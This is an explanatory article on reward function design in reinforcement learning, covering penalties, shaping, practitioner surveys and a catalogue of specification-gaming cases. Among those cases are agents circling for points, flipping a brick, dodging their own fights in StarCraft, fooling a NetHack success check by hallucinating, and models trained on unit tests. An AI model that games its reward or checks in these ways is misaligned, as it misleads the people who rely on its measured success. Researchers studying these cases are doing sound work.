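# Reward function engineering in reinforcement learning and the specification of admissible and forbidden behaviour

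## What a reward function is and how one gets written

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error, without being shown the right moves. A second program, the reward function, gives the agent a number after each move, and the learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the total. The doctoral thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) likens the number to a score in a game, as opposed to a road map. The designer of the reward function has to be able to rate solutions but need not know how to produce one, which is a large part of the method's appeal. The agent can therefore end up better at the task than any person, as happened in the board game Go in 2016. However, the designer controls the agent's behaviour only indirectly, by choosing numbers.

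### A character, a goal and some lava

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) built a small video-game arena where a character must walk to a green tile. On the way, it should stay out of lava and not run out of energy.

The *state* is the character's situation at one time step. The agent receives it as 53 numbers, including the character's position and speed, the direction of the tile, the level of the energy bar and 25 readings of whether the ground nearby is lava. The *action* is what the character does next, expressed as five numbers: two for movement and one each for turning, jumping and recharging. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It gives a probability to every possible action. In the arena, a neural network computes those probabilities, and training changes the network. An *episode*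 is one attempt, from the starting position until the character reaches the tile or time runs out.

The main reward is 1 on reaching the tile and 0 on every other step. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the *return*, and the agent learns to make the expected return as large as it can:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward function, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The arena uses 0.9, so a tile ten steps away is worth 0.35 to the agent and a tile fifty steps away about 0.005. At 0.99, the value Roy and colleagues used in a larger map, the tile fifty steps away is still worth 0.6.

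### The reward design problem

The return measures success by the reward function's standard. The designer usually has another standard, the *task metric*, such as how often the character reaches the tile and what share of its time it spends in lava. The task metric may be a formula or just somebody's opinion after watching the character play.

Why not use the task metric as the reward and be done with it? Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the question its standard form. They took their cue from evolution, which selects animals for reproductive success but equips them with hunger, thirst and curiosity. In their terms there is a fitness function $F$, which plays the part of the task metric, and a space of possible reward functions. Each reward function $r$, given to a particular learning agent in an environment drawn from some set, produces a history $h_r$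 of everything the agent does as it learns. The best reward function is the one whose histories have the highest expected fitness:

$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r} \mathbb{E}\left[F(h_r)\right]$$

Later work often uses a shorter version. *MLREF* (2026), for example, scores only the finished policy, so mistakes made during learning do not count.

The definition does not require $r^{*}$ to resemble $F$, and in the experiments of Singh and colleagues it did not. They put an agent in a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness went up by one for each time step on which the agent was not hungry. Water added no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and the agent became thirsty again with probability 0.1 per step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each a set of four numbers for the four combinations of hunger and thirst, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Many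 of them outperformed every reward based on fitness alone, and all those that did penalised thirst. Performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow band around that value did better than no penalty. Some other reward functions kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but its fitness was low because they rewarded not being thirsty so highly that it did not eat often enough.

A good reward function can include things the designer does not value for their own sake, in amounts that are hard to guess. It is also good only for a given learner and a given set of environments. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) tests the dependence on environments, using a reward function found by an automated search like that of Singh and colleagues. When the experimenters retrained the agent with a free action that reset its needs, which was unavailable during the search, learning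 collapsed to below the level of an agent trained on the task reward alone.

### Sparse and dense rewards

The reward of 1 for reaching the green tile is *sparse*, because almost every step earns nothing. A *dense* reward gives the agent feedback at nearly every step, such as a small positive reward for moving towards the tile and a small negative one for moving away. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that rewards that match the task metric exactly are often sparse, and designers often replace them with dense ones.

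At the start of training, the character moves more or less at random. If it never reaches the tile, every episode returns zero, and the algorithm cannot distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a video-generating model that received 1 for solving a puzzle and 0 otherwise. On mazes, which the model already solved 66.1% of the time, training with this reward raised its success rate to 72.9% after 1,000 steps. On a harder puzzle called FlowFree, its success rate started at 2.4% and finished at 2.5%.

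Language-model agents have the same problem. *T1* (2026) describes an agent that carries out long tasks in a computer terminal. An all-or-nothing reward gave zero to attempts that had met only some of a task's requirements, so *T1* replaced it with a count of the automatic checks each attempt passed.

An agent can still learn well from a sparse reward. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learning to turn a crystal to a target orientation trained more slowly with a sparse reward than with a dense one, but reached the same performance.

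Adding rewards for intermediate behaviour is called *reward shaping*. It requires the designer to guess the route to the goal, and the rewarded behaviour may not be what the task needs. If the green tile lies behind a pool of lava, a reward for getting closer draws the character towards the lava, even though the safe path first leads away from the tile. *AlphaCNOT* (2026), a program that looks for short quantum circuits, was trained with a reward based on distance from the solution. The agent needed this reward to learn anything, but it might also have learned to reduce the distance greedily and do no better than existing shortcuts, so its developers added a further phase of training on the plain reward. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) warn in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach, and that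 the designer sees only the faster learning. Some forms of shaping provably leave the optimal policies unchanged, but a designer has to choose them on purpose.

### Penalties and their weights

The lava and the energy bar still have to come into it somehow. The usual way is subtraction:

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - w_{\text{lava}}\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{in lava}} - w_{\text{energy}}\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{no energy}}$$

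$R$ is the main reward, including shaping. Each $\mathbf{1}$ is an indicator that equals 1 on steps where the unwanted behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, and each $w$ is a weight the designer picks. The version in Roy and colleagues has a third penalty, for not looking at a marker. *Reward engineering* is writing such a function by hand and adjusting its terms and weights until the trained agent behaves acceptably.

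The character ignores the requirement if the weight is too low and neglects the tile if it is too high. The right value in between is hard to guess, as an invented example shows. Suppose the safe path takes 30 steps and a short cut takes 20, with steps 10 to 14 in lava. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no shaping, arriving at step 20 is worth 0.122 and arriving at step 30 is worth 0.042, so the short cut gains about 0.079. The five lava steps subtract 1.43 times $w_{\text{lava}}$, so the short cut gives the higher return whenever the weight is below roughly 0.055. With the same paths and a discount factor of 0.99, that threshold drops to about 0.018.

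Now suppose the weight is 10 and the character sometimes slips into the lava for one step while following the safe path. A slip at step 10 subtracts about 3.5 from its score, while arriving adds only 0.042. If it slips on more than about one trip in eighty, it does better on average by standing still, which scores zero.

Knox and colleagues discuss the same trap in self-driving cars. Under a heavy penalty for collisions, a learning algorithm may correctly find that its current policy drives too badly to be worth the risk, and get stuck on not moving. The penalty that works therefore depends on how well the agent already drives. They suggest that a designer could set the true penalty by real-world standards, then train with a smaller one and raise it to full size as the driving improves.

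Even the sign of a term can have side effects, because reaching the tile ends the episode. A steady bonus for standing on safe ground gives the character a reason to delay reaching the tile so it can collect more of the bonus. A steady penalty, as Roy and colleagues note, can push an agent to end the episode as soon as possible by any means.

### The design loop

Designers can't derive the right weights from the task, so they find them by trial and error. Roy and colleagues divide the work into four steps. The engineer describes the desired behaviour, writes a reward function for which that behaviour would be optimal, trains an agent on it, and checks what the agent does. If the agent doesn't behave as described, the engineer revises the reward function and trains again. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) notes that this procedure is jokingly called "graduate student descent"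 and compares systems that replace the engineer with a language model.

In the arena, a designer might go through several rounds of changes. The first reward function rewards only reaching the tile, and the trained character runs to it straight through the lava. The designer adds a lava penalty, and the next character never leaves its starting patch. When the designer halves the penalty's weight, the character goes around the lava, but the detour is so long that it arrives with an empty energy bar. An energy penalty fixes that but makes moving less attractive in general, so the lava weight, which had been about right, is now wrong. Each round takes a full training run, which was 3 million time steps when Roy and colleagues tested different weights in the arena, and up to 50 million in their larger map.

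Roy's thesis gives several reasons why the effect of an edit to the reward function is hard to predict: rewards accumulate over time, discounting distorts them, and the components compete with one another. The designer also pictures only a handful of situations while writing the function, and the agent encounters others as it explores.

A failed run is also ambiguous. The second step of the loop concerns the optimal policy for a reward function, but the training algorithms used in the third step are not guaranteed to find it. If the character ends up in the lava, the reward function may favour that behaviour, or the reward function may be fine and the algorithm may have settled on a worse policy. Booth and colleagues gave the same reward function to two standard learning algorithms, DDQN and A2C, in a modified version of the food-and-water grid, and counted the time steps without hunger over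 5,000 training episodes. The average total was 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. Thirty further runs gave a smaller gap, but the 90% intervals still did not overlap (about 95,000 to 183,000 for DDQN, and below 60,000 for A2C). A designer who had tried only A2C would probably have rejected a workable reward function.

Knox and colleagues offer a partial test of whether the reward function is to blame when an agent misbehaves. The designer takes an episode containing the misbehaviour, writes a version with the misbehaviour removed and as little else changed as possible, and calculates the return of each. If the bad episode has the higher return, the reward function is likely to be at fault. If not, the algorithm or the length of training is a more likely cause. The test needs no new training run, but the designer must have noticed the misbehaviour and be able to describe the better episode.

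*Reward hacking*, or specification gaming, occurs when an agent does well on a proxy reward, which only partly matches the designer's wishes, but badly on the true reward (*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, 2026). For example, a household robot rewarded for minimising visible clutter might hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, *AI Finds A Way*, 2026). Knox and colleagues think the terms are unfair because they imply that the agent is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed reward function.

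Much of the work in the loop goes into choosing weights, which are only a means of getting the intended behaviour. The designer of the arena wants the character to stay out of the lava 99% of the time. Roy and colleagues propose writing this as a constraint and letting the training procedure find the weight. Would stating permitted and forbidden behaviour directly in this way save the work of engineering a reward?

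## What surveys and observed design sessions show about reward design

Whether constraints would save work depends on how much work reward engineering takes and how often it goes wrong. Researchers have studied this by checking published reward functions, sending out questionnaires, watching designers work and interviewing game developers.

### Eight checks on published reward functions

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers in which an agent learns to drive by reinforcement learning (2021; journal version 2023). They included every such paper they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from venues devoted to driving. They chose ten for close study and wrote to the authors to fill in what the papers left out. They then applied eight "sanity checks", most of which need only pencil and paper. A reward function that fails any of the first four is flawed, while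 failing any of the others is a warning.

| Check | Question to ask | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward encourage a way of driving instead of a result? | 13 of 19 used shaping |
| Preference order | Does the better of two drives get the higher return? | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | At what crash rate does driving score the same as staying parked? | None of 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
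| Loopholes | Does the trained agent keep doing something unwanted that earns reward? | No catastrophic case, one mild one |
| Missing attributes | Is a result that people care about, such as passenger comfort, absent? | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Do two terms measure the same result, such as collisions and repair costs? | No count |
| Trial and error | Did the designers tune the reward until the agent performed better? | All 8 teams that described their process |
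| Incomplete description | Does the paper omit the reward function, discount factor, ending conditions or length of a time step? | 9 of 10 |

The 13 papers with shaping rewarded behaviour such as keeping to the centre of the lane, steering straight and overtaking. Good drivers usually do these things, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from an erratic driver. Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers studied closely, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping would leave the best policy unchanged. In one of them, on race driving, the developers reported that the car missed the best line because the reward kept it in the middle of the track.

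### Crash or stay parked?

The preference-order check calculates the returns of two drives that almost anyone would rank the same way. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. One reward function came from the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator. The function gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 per km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 0.00002 for a total wreck and 2 for ending up entirely in the opposite lane.

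On a route of one kilometre, a car that crashes at 60 km/h collects 500 points for distance and 3 for speed, and loses 2 for leaving its lane. The penalty for the collision is too small to show up in the total of 501. A parked car gets 0, and a completed drive gets 1,003. An agent that cannot yet finish the route therefore scores far higher by driving and crashing than by staying parked. Of the ten papers studied closely, one made collisions impossible, and seven of the other nine had reward functions that favoured crashing over staying parked.

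For the two reward functions that passed, Knox and colleagues worked out how often the car could crash before driving scored no better than staying parked. If $p$ is the share of trips that succeed at that point of indifference, and $G$ is the return of each kind of trip, then

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

One of the two was for getting across an intersection. It subtracts 0.01 per time step of a fifth of a second, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for reaching the other side. A successful crossing takes about four seconds, or 20 steps, and returns 0.8. A crash halfway returns −10.1. Sitting still until the 20-second limit returns −1. Solving for $p$ gives

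$$p = \frac{-1 + 10.1}{0.8 + 10.1} \approx 0.835$$

Driving scores better than waiting as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one crossing in six. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so that threshold is roughly one crash every 110 metres.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of a drunk teenager by taking US crash statistics for drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplying the risk by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as that teenager and still score as well as a parked car. Knox and colleagues had to assume many of the speeds and route lengths, but the gap is wide enough to tolerate large errors in those assumptions. One of the nine papers used a racing video game, where real-world safety doesn't matter. Some of the leniency may also have been deliberate, since a heavy crash penalty can teach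 an agent early in training not to move. Even so, a designer who had done these calculations would at least have known how often a car could crash and still score well.

All eight teams that described their process wrote a weighted sum and then adjusted its terms or weights until the agent drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues object that this changes the problem to suit one attempt at solving it, so the finished reward function may work only with the algorithm and training length the team used. But they also suggest that trial and error may be why they found no catastrophic loopholes, since a designer who saw one would have patched it.

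### What practitioners say they do

Booth and colleagues put similar questions to 24 practitioners from the AI research divisions of two large companies and from two US universities. All had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two (92%) had refined their latest one by trial and error, and 15 had used shaping. Respondents could give several answers about how they wrote the first version; 15 said they had started from somebody else's reward function, and only ten said they had started from a performance objective for the task.

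Survey respondents mostly judged a reward function by the results of training with it. Eighteen watched the agent after training, and 15 plotted its performance. Only two scored example episodes, the method used in the two checks above. Seven had caught the agent using a loophole and changed the reward to close it. Thirteen had changed the reward because the agent had stopped improving before it performed well enough, and 11 had changed the algorithm or its settings for the same reason.

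Trial and error is almost certainly the normal method of reward design. It was used by 22 of the 24 volunteers surveyed and in eight of eight cases in the driving papers, though a sample of 24 volunteers can't give an exact rate for the whole field. The questionnaire did not cover how many rounds it took.

### Thirty designers and a hungry agent

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people work on Hungry Thirsty, the food-and-water grid of Singh, Lewis and Barto. An episode lasts 200 steps, food and water are in randomly chosen corners, and walls block some moves. The rules for hunger and thirst are the same as before, and the task metric is again the number of steps without hunger.

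The designer enters four numbers in this order: hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither. The task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1], and all the available algorithms could learn from it.

The participants came from four US research universities: 17 doctoral students, seven undergraduates, five master's students and one postdoctoral researcher. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents before submitting the best combination. They thought aloud while an experimenter took notes. Each participant received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 worked on a grid of 36 squares and struggled, so the researchers cut it to 16 squares for the rest.

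The researchers calculated a near-optimal policy for each submitted reward function directly from the rules of the grid, so that bad luck in training would not affect the result. A reward function passed if this policy kept the agent as well fed as the policy for [0, 0, 1, 1] did in all 12 arrangements of food and water. Sixteen of the 30 failed (53%). Most of the failures depended on the layout. Twenty-five reward functions passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. A designer who trained on an easy layout could have seen a well-fed agent and concluded that the reward function was fine.

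Participant P25 submitted the rewards [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], reasoning that satisfying both needs is best, satisfying neither is worst, and being free of thirst is better than being free of hunger. This ranking of situations is sensible, because an agent that isn't thirsty can at least eat. However, the best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever.

Some rough arithmetic, without discounting, shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the small grid. An agent that keeps drinking is hungry but never thirsty, so it earns 0.3 per step. Now let it walk to the food instead, and suppose it is lucky enough not to become thirsty on the way, which has a probability of about 39%. It earns:

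- 2.7 for nine steps of walking while hungry
- 9 for nine meals, the average number before thirst returns
- −0.35 for the step on which it eats and becomes thirsty
- −9 for nine steps back to the water, hungry and thirsty

The lucky trip earns 2.35 in 28 steps, whereas drinking for as long earns 8.4. The trip earns even less if the agent becomes thirsty on the way out. Under [0, 0, 1, 1], the same lucky trip earns 10 and drinking earns nothing.

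Lowering the 0.3 to zero would not repair this reward function alone. The lucky trip would then total −0.35, still less than the zero for staying at the water, because the penalties on the way back cancel out the rewards for the meals. The four numbers have to be chosen together, and the right values depend on the distances and on how quickly thirst returns, neither of which appears in the reward function.

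Booth and colleagues think this way of working is the main cause of the failures. 83% of the participants scored the four situations one at a time by how good each seemed, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over an episode. Noticing the problem did not always help. One participant, P23, warned that an agent might collect positive rewards at the water instead of looking for food, but submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. This function worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners and failed when they were in opposite corners.

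Nearly all participants (97%) used shaping, although the task did not need it. They tried 4.1 different reward functions on average. Many were still students, and the researchers counted anyone who had passed an in-depth course on reinforcement learning as an expert. Participants might have done better with more experience or more than an hour. But the task was easier than most real design problems, because it was tiny, its metric was known exactly, and copying that metric into the four boxes would have passed the test.

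### Reward functions that suit one learner

Booth and colleagues called a second kind of failure *overfitting*, a term that in machine learning usually describes a model that does well on its training data and badly on new data. An overfitted reward function does well with the algorithm and settings the designer used while tuning it, but does worse than some alternative reward function across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

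The researchers first looked for this without human designers. They filled the four boxes with every combination of nine values between −1 and 1 and dropped the obviously wrong ones, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents with each one using Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and ranked the reward functions by how well their agents ate. Then they changed one setting and ranked them again.

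Kendall's tau, the measure of agreement, is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07, and lowering it from 0.99 to 0.5 gave 0.04. Changing the learning rate, which sets how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates, gave 0.11. One reward function, [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], kept the agent fed for between 5,000 and 20,000 steps over a whole training run at a discount factor of 0.99, and for between 87,000 and 102,000 at 0.8.

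The researchers also compared four algorithms on 107 reward functions the participants had written. Agreement between algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. In the same experiment, one reward function worked with DDQN but failed with A2C.

Reward design is less hopeless than these figures suggest. With only ten runs per reward function, each ranking is noisy, and noise pushes the correlation towards zero. A low correlation across thousands of mostly arbitrary reward functions also doesn't rule out that some work well in many settings. The winner at a discount factor of 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which is the task metric on a different scale. When the researchers retrained agents with it 1,000 times at each of the other two discount factors, it did at least as well as the winners there, though it clearly lost at the higher learning rate. Among the participants' reward functions, the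 plain task metric came first with two of the four algorithms. On this small task, using the task metric as the reward was therefore usually the safest choice.

Booth and colleagues examined the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was correct at least in the easy layouts. They trained new agents on every reward function these participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the participants (68%), a discarded reward function beat the submitted one by a wide margin with at least one algorithm. Participant P20, for example, discarded a reward function that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

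This definition of overfitting is broad, because a reward function counts as overfit if it is outperformed with any one of three algorithms. When the researchers compared averages over all three, the count fell to 11 of 24 (46%). Neither test used the algorithm settings that the participants had chosen, so a submitted reward function may still have been the best for its designer's own agent.

### Predicting behaviour from the numbers

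Practitioners might avoid some of these rounds by reading a reward function carefully before training on it. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) gave 11 practitioners pairs of Hungry Thirsty reward functions, taken or adapted from those that Booth and colleagues had collected. Participants also saw a ranking of 12 example episodes, with video clips, and picked the reward function that fitted the ranking better. The researchers then checked which function in each pair trained better agents.

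Without further help, participants picked the better of two reward functions 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Three of them made no mistakes, but 55% did no better than chance. Taking longer did not seem to help. One participant found it "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess" the result.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) studied more experienced people on a harder task, Lunar Lander, a simple game in which a spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. Its reward function has eight terms, including progress towards the pad, tilt, engine use, crashing and landing safely. Eleven practitioners with master's degrees or doctorates set the weights for these terms. Six had a scoring tool, and the other five show how practitioners set weights without one.

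Those five saw 15 pairs of video clips with an expert's preference for each pair. After every change of weights, they could check whether the preferred clip got the higher return. They each made between 8 and 86 adjustments, about 50 on average. The researchers then trained agents on each finished reward function and counted how often the spacecraft landed with at least one leg on the pad. Agents trained on four of the five reward functions never landed this way. Those trained on the fifth, whose designer had made the most adjustments, did so 99% of the time.

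One of the failed reward functions had weights with no obvious flaw. They were positive for touching down and landing safely, and negative for distance, tilt, engine use and crashing. Another gave 20 points for a crash and 100 for a safe landing. Designers usually train agents while they tune a reward function, but these participants did not, and a few training runs might have exposed the worst mistakes. Five participants are also too few to estimate a failure rate.

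In both Lunar Lander and Hungry Thirsty, the reward terms were already written, and participants only had to choose the numbers. Roy, Girgis and colleagues want the training procedure to choose such numbers instead, so the studies support their complaint about weights. The studies don't show whether stating constraints is easier, because no participant tried it. Constraints also wouldn't supply a term that the designer forgot, such as passenger comfort in the driving papers.

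### Interviews with developers

For *It's Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time* (2020), Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann interviewed 17 people who make computer-controlled characters for commercial games. Seven worked at large studios, four at small independent ones and six at industrial research labs. The researchers found them through personal referrals and recorded more than 21 hours of interviews. Those at the labs used machine learning, including reinforcement learning, and built demonstrations for commercial games rather than finished products.

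A designer in the lab group followed the usual design loop, and each round took days because the team's computers could run only one experiment at a time. An engineer had started with an agent that gathered five samples of experience per second but needed a couple of million, so one experiment would have taken weeks. Much of the delay came from games that could not run faster than normal speed and from bugs in unfinished builds. A better way of specifying behaviour would fix neither problem, but each round it avoided would save days.

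Checking the results also took time. Three of the developers who used reinforcement learning said that training graphs were a poor guide to what the agent would do. One had learned to suspect reward hacking when returns were very high. The developers had to watch recordings or play against the agent, which one called tedious. Some also wanted qualities that are hard to measure, such as being fun to play against, which is as awkward to write as a constraint as it is as a reward.

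Developers who did not use reinforcement learning had similar trouble setting numbers by hand. Some of their characters choose actions by comparing scores, which the developer sets through dozens of parameters and curves. The developers found these parameters and curves extremely tedious to tune, and one warned that changing one parameter without making matching changes elsewhere quickly led to dangerous behaviour.

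More recent interviews about language models support the same conclusion. Epoch AI, a research group, asked about the environments companies use to train these models by reinforcement learning. Interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as a key mark of quality, and said that achieving it takes extensive iteration on both the environments and the tasks.

None of these studies measured how many hours an industry team spends on a reward function, or what share of a project that is. The evidence on professional practice has not grown much since. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a more formal procedure, but still relies on the driving review and on Booth and colleagues to show that experts design by trial and error. There is therefore no measured baseline for claims that constraints would save a given amount of work.

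## Recorded cases of agents exploiting their reward

The main evidence of what trained agents do with faulty reward functions comes from collected cases, while surveys and observed sessions show only how designers work. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) described a list of about 60 cases that they had compiled from older lists and other researchers' contributions. In August 2026, Dharna and colleagues published 26 longer accounts, 16 of which were new and came from the researchers involved.

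The recorded cases show that agents exploit their rewards, and in what ways. They don't show how often this happens, because people submit the cases that surprised them and nobody counts the training runs that went as planned. The survey of practitioners and the review of driving papers found loopholes in only a minority of cases.

Dharna and colleagues sort their cases by what was wrong with the task. In some, the reward is flawed, so the agent can follow the rules of its environment and still earn reward for something the designer did not want. The usual fix is to rewrite the reward. In others, the reward measures success fairly, but the environment lacks a rule that the designer took for granted, and the fix is to add that rule. The distinction is not sharp, since the reward and the environment define the task together. It still matters for the proposal by Roy, Girgis and colleagues, because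 stating a prohibition is a natural way to supply a missing rule but a roundabout way to correct a flawed reward.

### A boat race without a finish

OpenAI included CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming that an agent with a high score would finish the race. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and none directly for finishing.

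The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players, according to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016).

The boat passes a limited number of targets if it races, but it can collect points in the lagoon for as long as the episode lasts. If finishing the race meant hitting 60 targets of equal value (an invented number), circling the lagoon and hitting three targets a lap would earn more points from the 21st lap onwards. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have gone in circles if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had no lagoon. A designer could therefore not have found the flaw by reading the reward function alone.

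OpenAI suggested imitating human players, asking people to rate episodes, or learning a common-sense reward from many similar games, but did not report trying any of these on the boat. Banning the boat from going the wrong way would have been a poor fix, because it could still have followed any loop that runs in the right direction. The researchers wanted the boat to finish the race, so requiring or rewarding that would have worked better.

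### The upside-down brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The agent learned nothing from a sparse reward of 1 for a finished stack, so the researchers added smaller rewards for reaching the brick and for lifting it.

Krakovna and colleagues describe a version of the lifting reward that depended on the height of the brick's bottom face. Turning the brick upside down raises that face without any lifting, so the agent flipped the brick and left it there. A fuller description of a stacked brick would also require its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick, and its top face to be above its bottom face, a condition nobody would mention to a person.

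Popov and colleagues ran into two more failures while writing the reward. In one, the agent gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the other, it kept holding the brick instead of stacking it, because letting go ended the reward for holding before the reward for stacking began.

The final version had five terms, and agents trained on it learned the whole task. The researchers also found that they could drop most of these terms by starting each episode at a random point along a successful attempt by a controller that could already do the task. From there, the agent often completed the stack on its own, so the plain reward of 1 was enough. Every agent learned to stack within a million time steps. The method needs a trained controller or a human demonstrator to supply the starting points, so some of the work shifts from designing the reward to obtaining those points. But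 it removes the terms that had gone wrong, whereas better weights or a constraint would have left them in place.

### Two exploits in StarCraft

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge consists of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a separate agent controls each unit in a team. Dharna and colleagues report two exploits from its development, one of each kind.

In StarCraft, designers who wanted their agents to defeat the enemy gave them a dense reward for damage, measured as lost health or shield. But the Protoss, one of the game's races, have shields that grow back. Instead of finishing off Protoss units, the agents let the shields recover and then shot them down again. This let them collect the reward repeatedly without getting closer to defeating the enemy. The designers patched the exploit.

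The other exploit appeared in training without shaping. Rewards rose, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. Then they watched the battles and saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. Outside that area, the game's built-in computer player, which was fairly good at winning, took over the team. The reward was sound, since the team did win, but no rule required the agents to do the fighting.

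The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in player could no longer step in. They could instead have penalised the handover, as Dharna and colleagues note, or constrained the time spent outside the area. Changing the software was better because it made the exploit impossible without requiring them to set a penalty weight or a time threshold.

### Rules that nobody had written down

Another OpenAI project had two teams of agents play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable boxes, ramps and walls. At first the playground had no edge. The hiders, who had a head start, picked up a wall and ran backwards with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers stopped this by enclosing the playground and adding a penalty for going far outside it.

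After many rounds of the inventive play the researchers had hoped for, the agents found faults in the simulated physics. Seekers climbed onto boxes and "surfed" them to the hiders' shelters, which worked because agents could push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. Hiders pushed ramps into a corner at the right angle, so that the ramps went through the wall and out of reach.

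Each repair stopped the behaviour it targeted but did not prevent the next one. A list of prohibitions has the same weakness, because a designer could easily think of "stay inside the playground" in advance but would be unlikely to think of "do not propel a box while standing on it".

A fusion experiment at the Swiss Plasma Center supports stating prohibitions explicitly, even when experts take them for granted. Researchers trained an agent to control the magnetic coils that hold hot plasma in place inside a reactor. The first successful controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible. But it used coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine, and the physicists asked the team not to do it again. No engineer would have used the coils that way, but nobody had thought to include that restriction in the training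 procedure.

The team removed the coils from the agent's available actions and retrained it. The new controller performed the task without the strain. Removing an action fully fixes the problem if the agent never needs that action. If the coils had been useful occasionally, the team would have needed a constraint limiting their use.

Dharna and colleagues also describe a standard test in which a simulated humanoid has to walk forward and the episode ends if its torso drops below a set height. One group removed this cutoff so that a search for varied gaits could find other ways of moving. The humanoid fell over at once and propelled itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground. The cutoff is mainly meant to save computing time and make learning more stable, but it had also ruled out gaits like this one, which don't count as walking.

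### When the detector is wrong

One research task in the dungeon game NetHack is to reach the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. Klissarov and colleagues (2024) trained an agent with an additional reward based on a language model's judgement of what looks like progress. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts, whereas earlier methods had often failed.

The agent never went down to the Oracle. It stayed on the first level, hunted for a monster called a yellow mold and ate it. Eating the mold causes hallucinations, which change how every monster on the screen looks at each step. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted this as reaching her.

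A constraint would not have prevented this unless its designer had known about the mold. Constraints also rely on programs that detect behaviour, so an agent can exploit errors in a cost as well as in a reward. A requirement to "end up next to the Oracle", for example, would have used the same faulty check.

Earlier algorithms had not found this loophole, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored more thoroughly. Krakovna and colleagues had already argued more generally that when a specification is slightly wrong, a strong algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one would miss. A reward function that has caused no trouble may therefore fail when someone improves the learning algorithm.

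More prior knowledge can also help prevent reward exploitation. An agent in Minecraft learned to make a crafting table appear in its inventory without building one, by clicking on the recipe and closing the window too early. The reward function counted this table, although the agent could not use it to make the next tool. The researchers kept the faulty reward function but started from a model that had specialised in the first few minutes of human play, when people often build real tables. The problem did not occur with this model because the agent was likely to try different actions.

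### Language models and unit tests

When developers train language models on programming tasks, the reward often comes from *unit tests*, short programs that run a piece of code and check its output. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), developers usually build such tasks by taking a public software project and resetting it to its state before somebody fixed a particular bug. The model receives a description of the bug and edits the code. Its reward depends on whether the result passes hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code.

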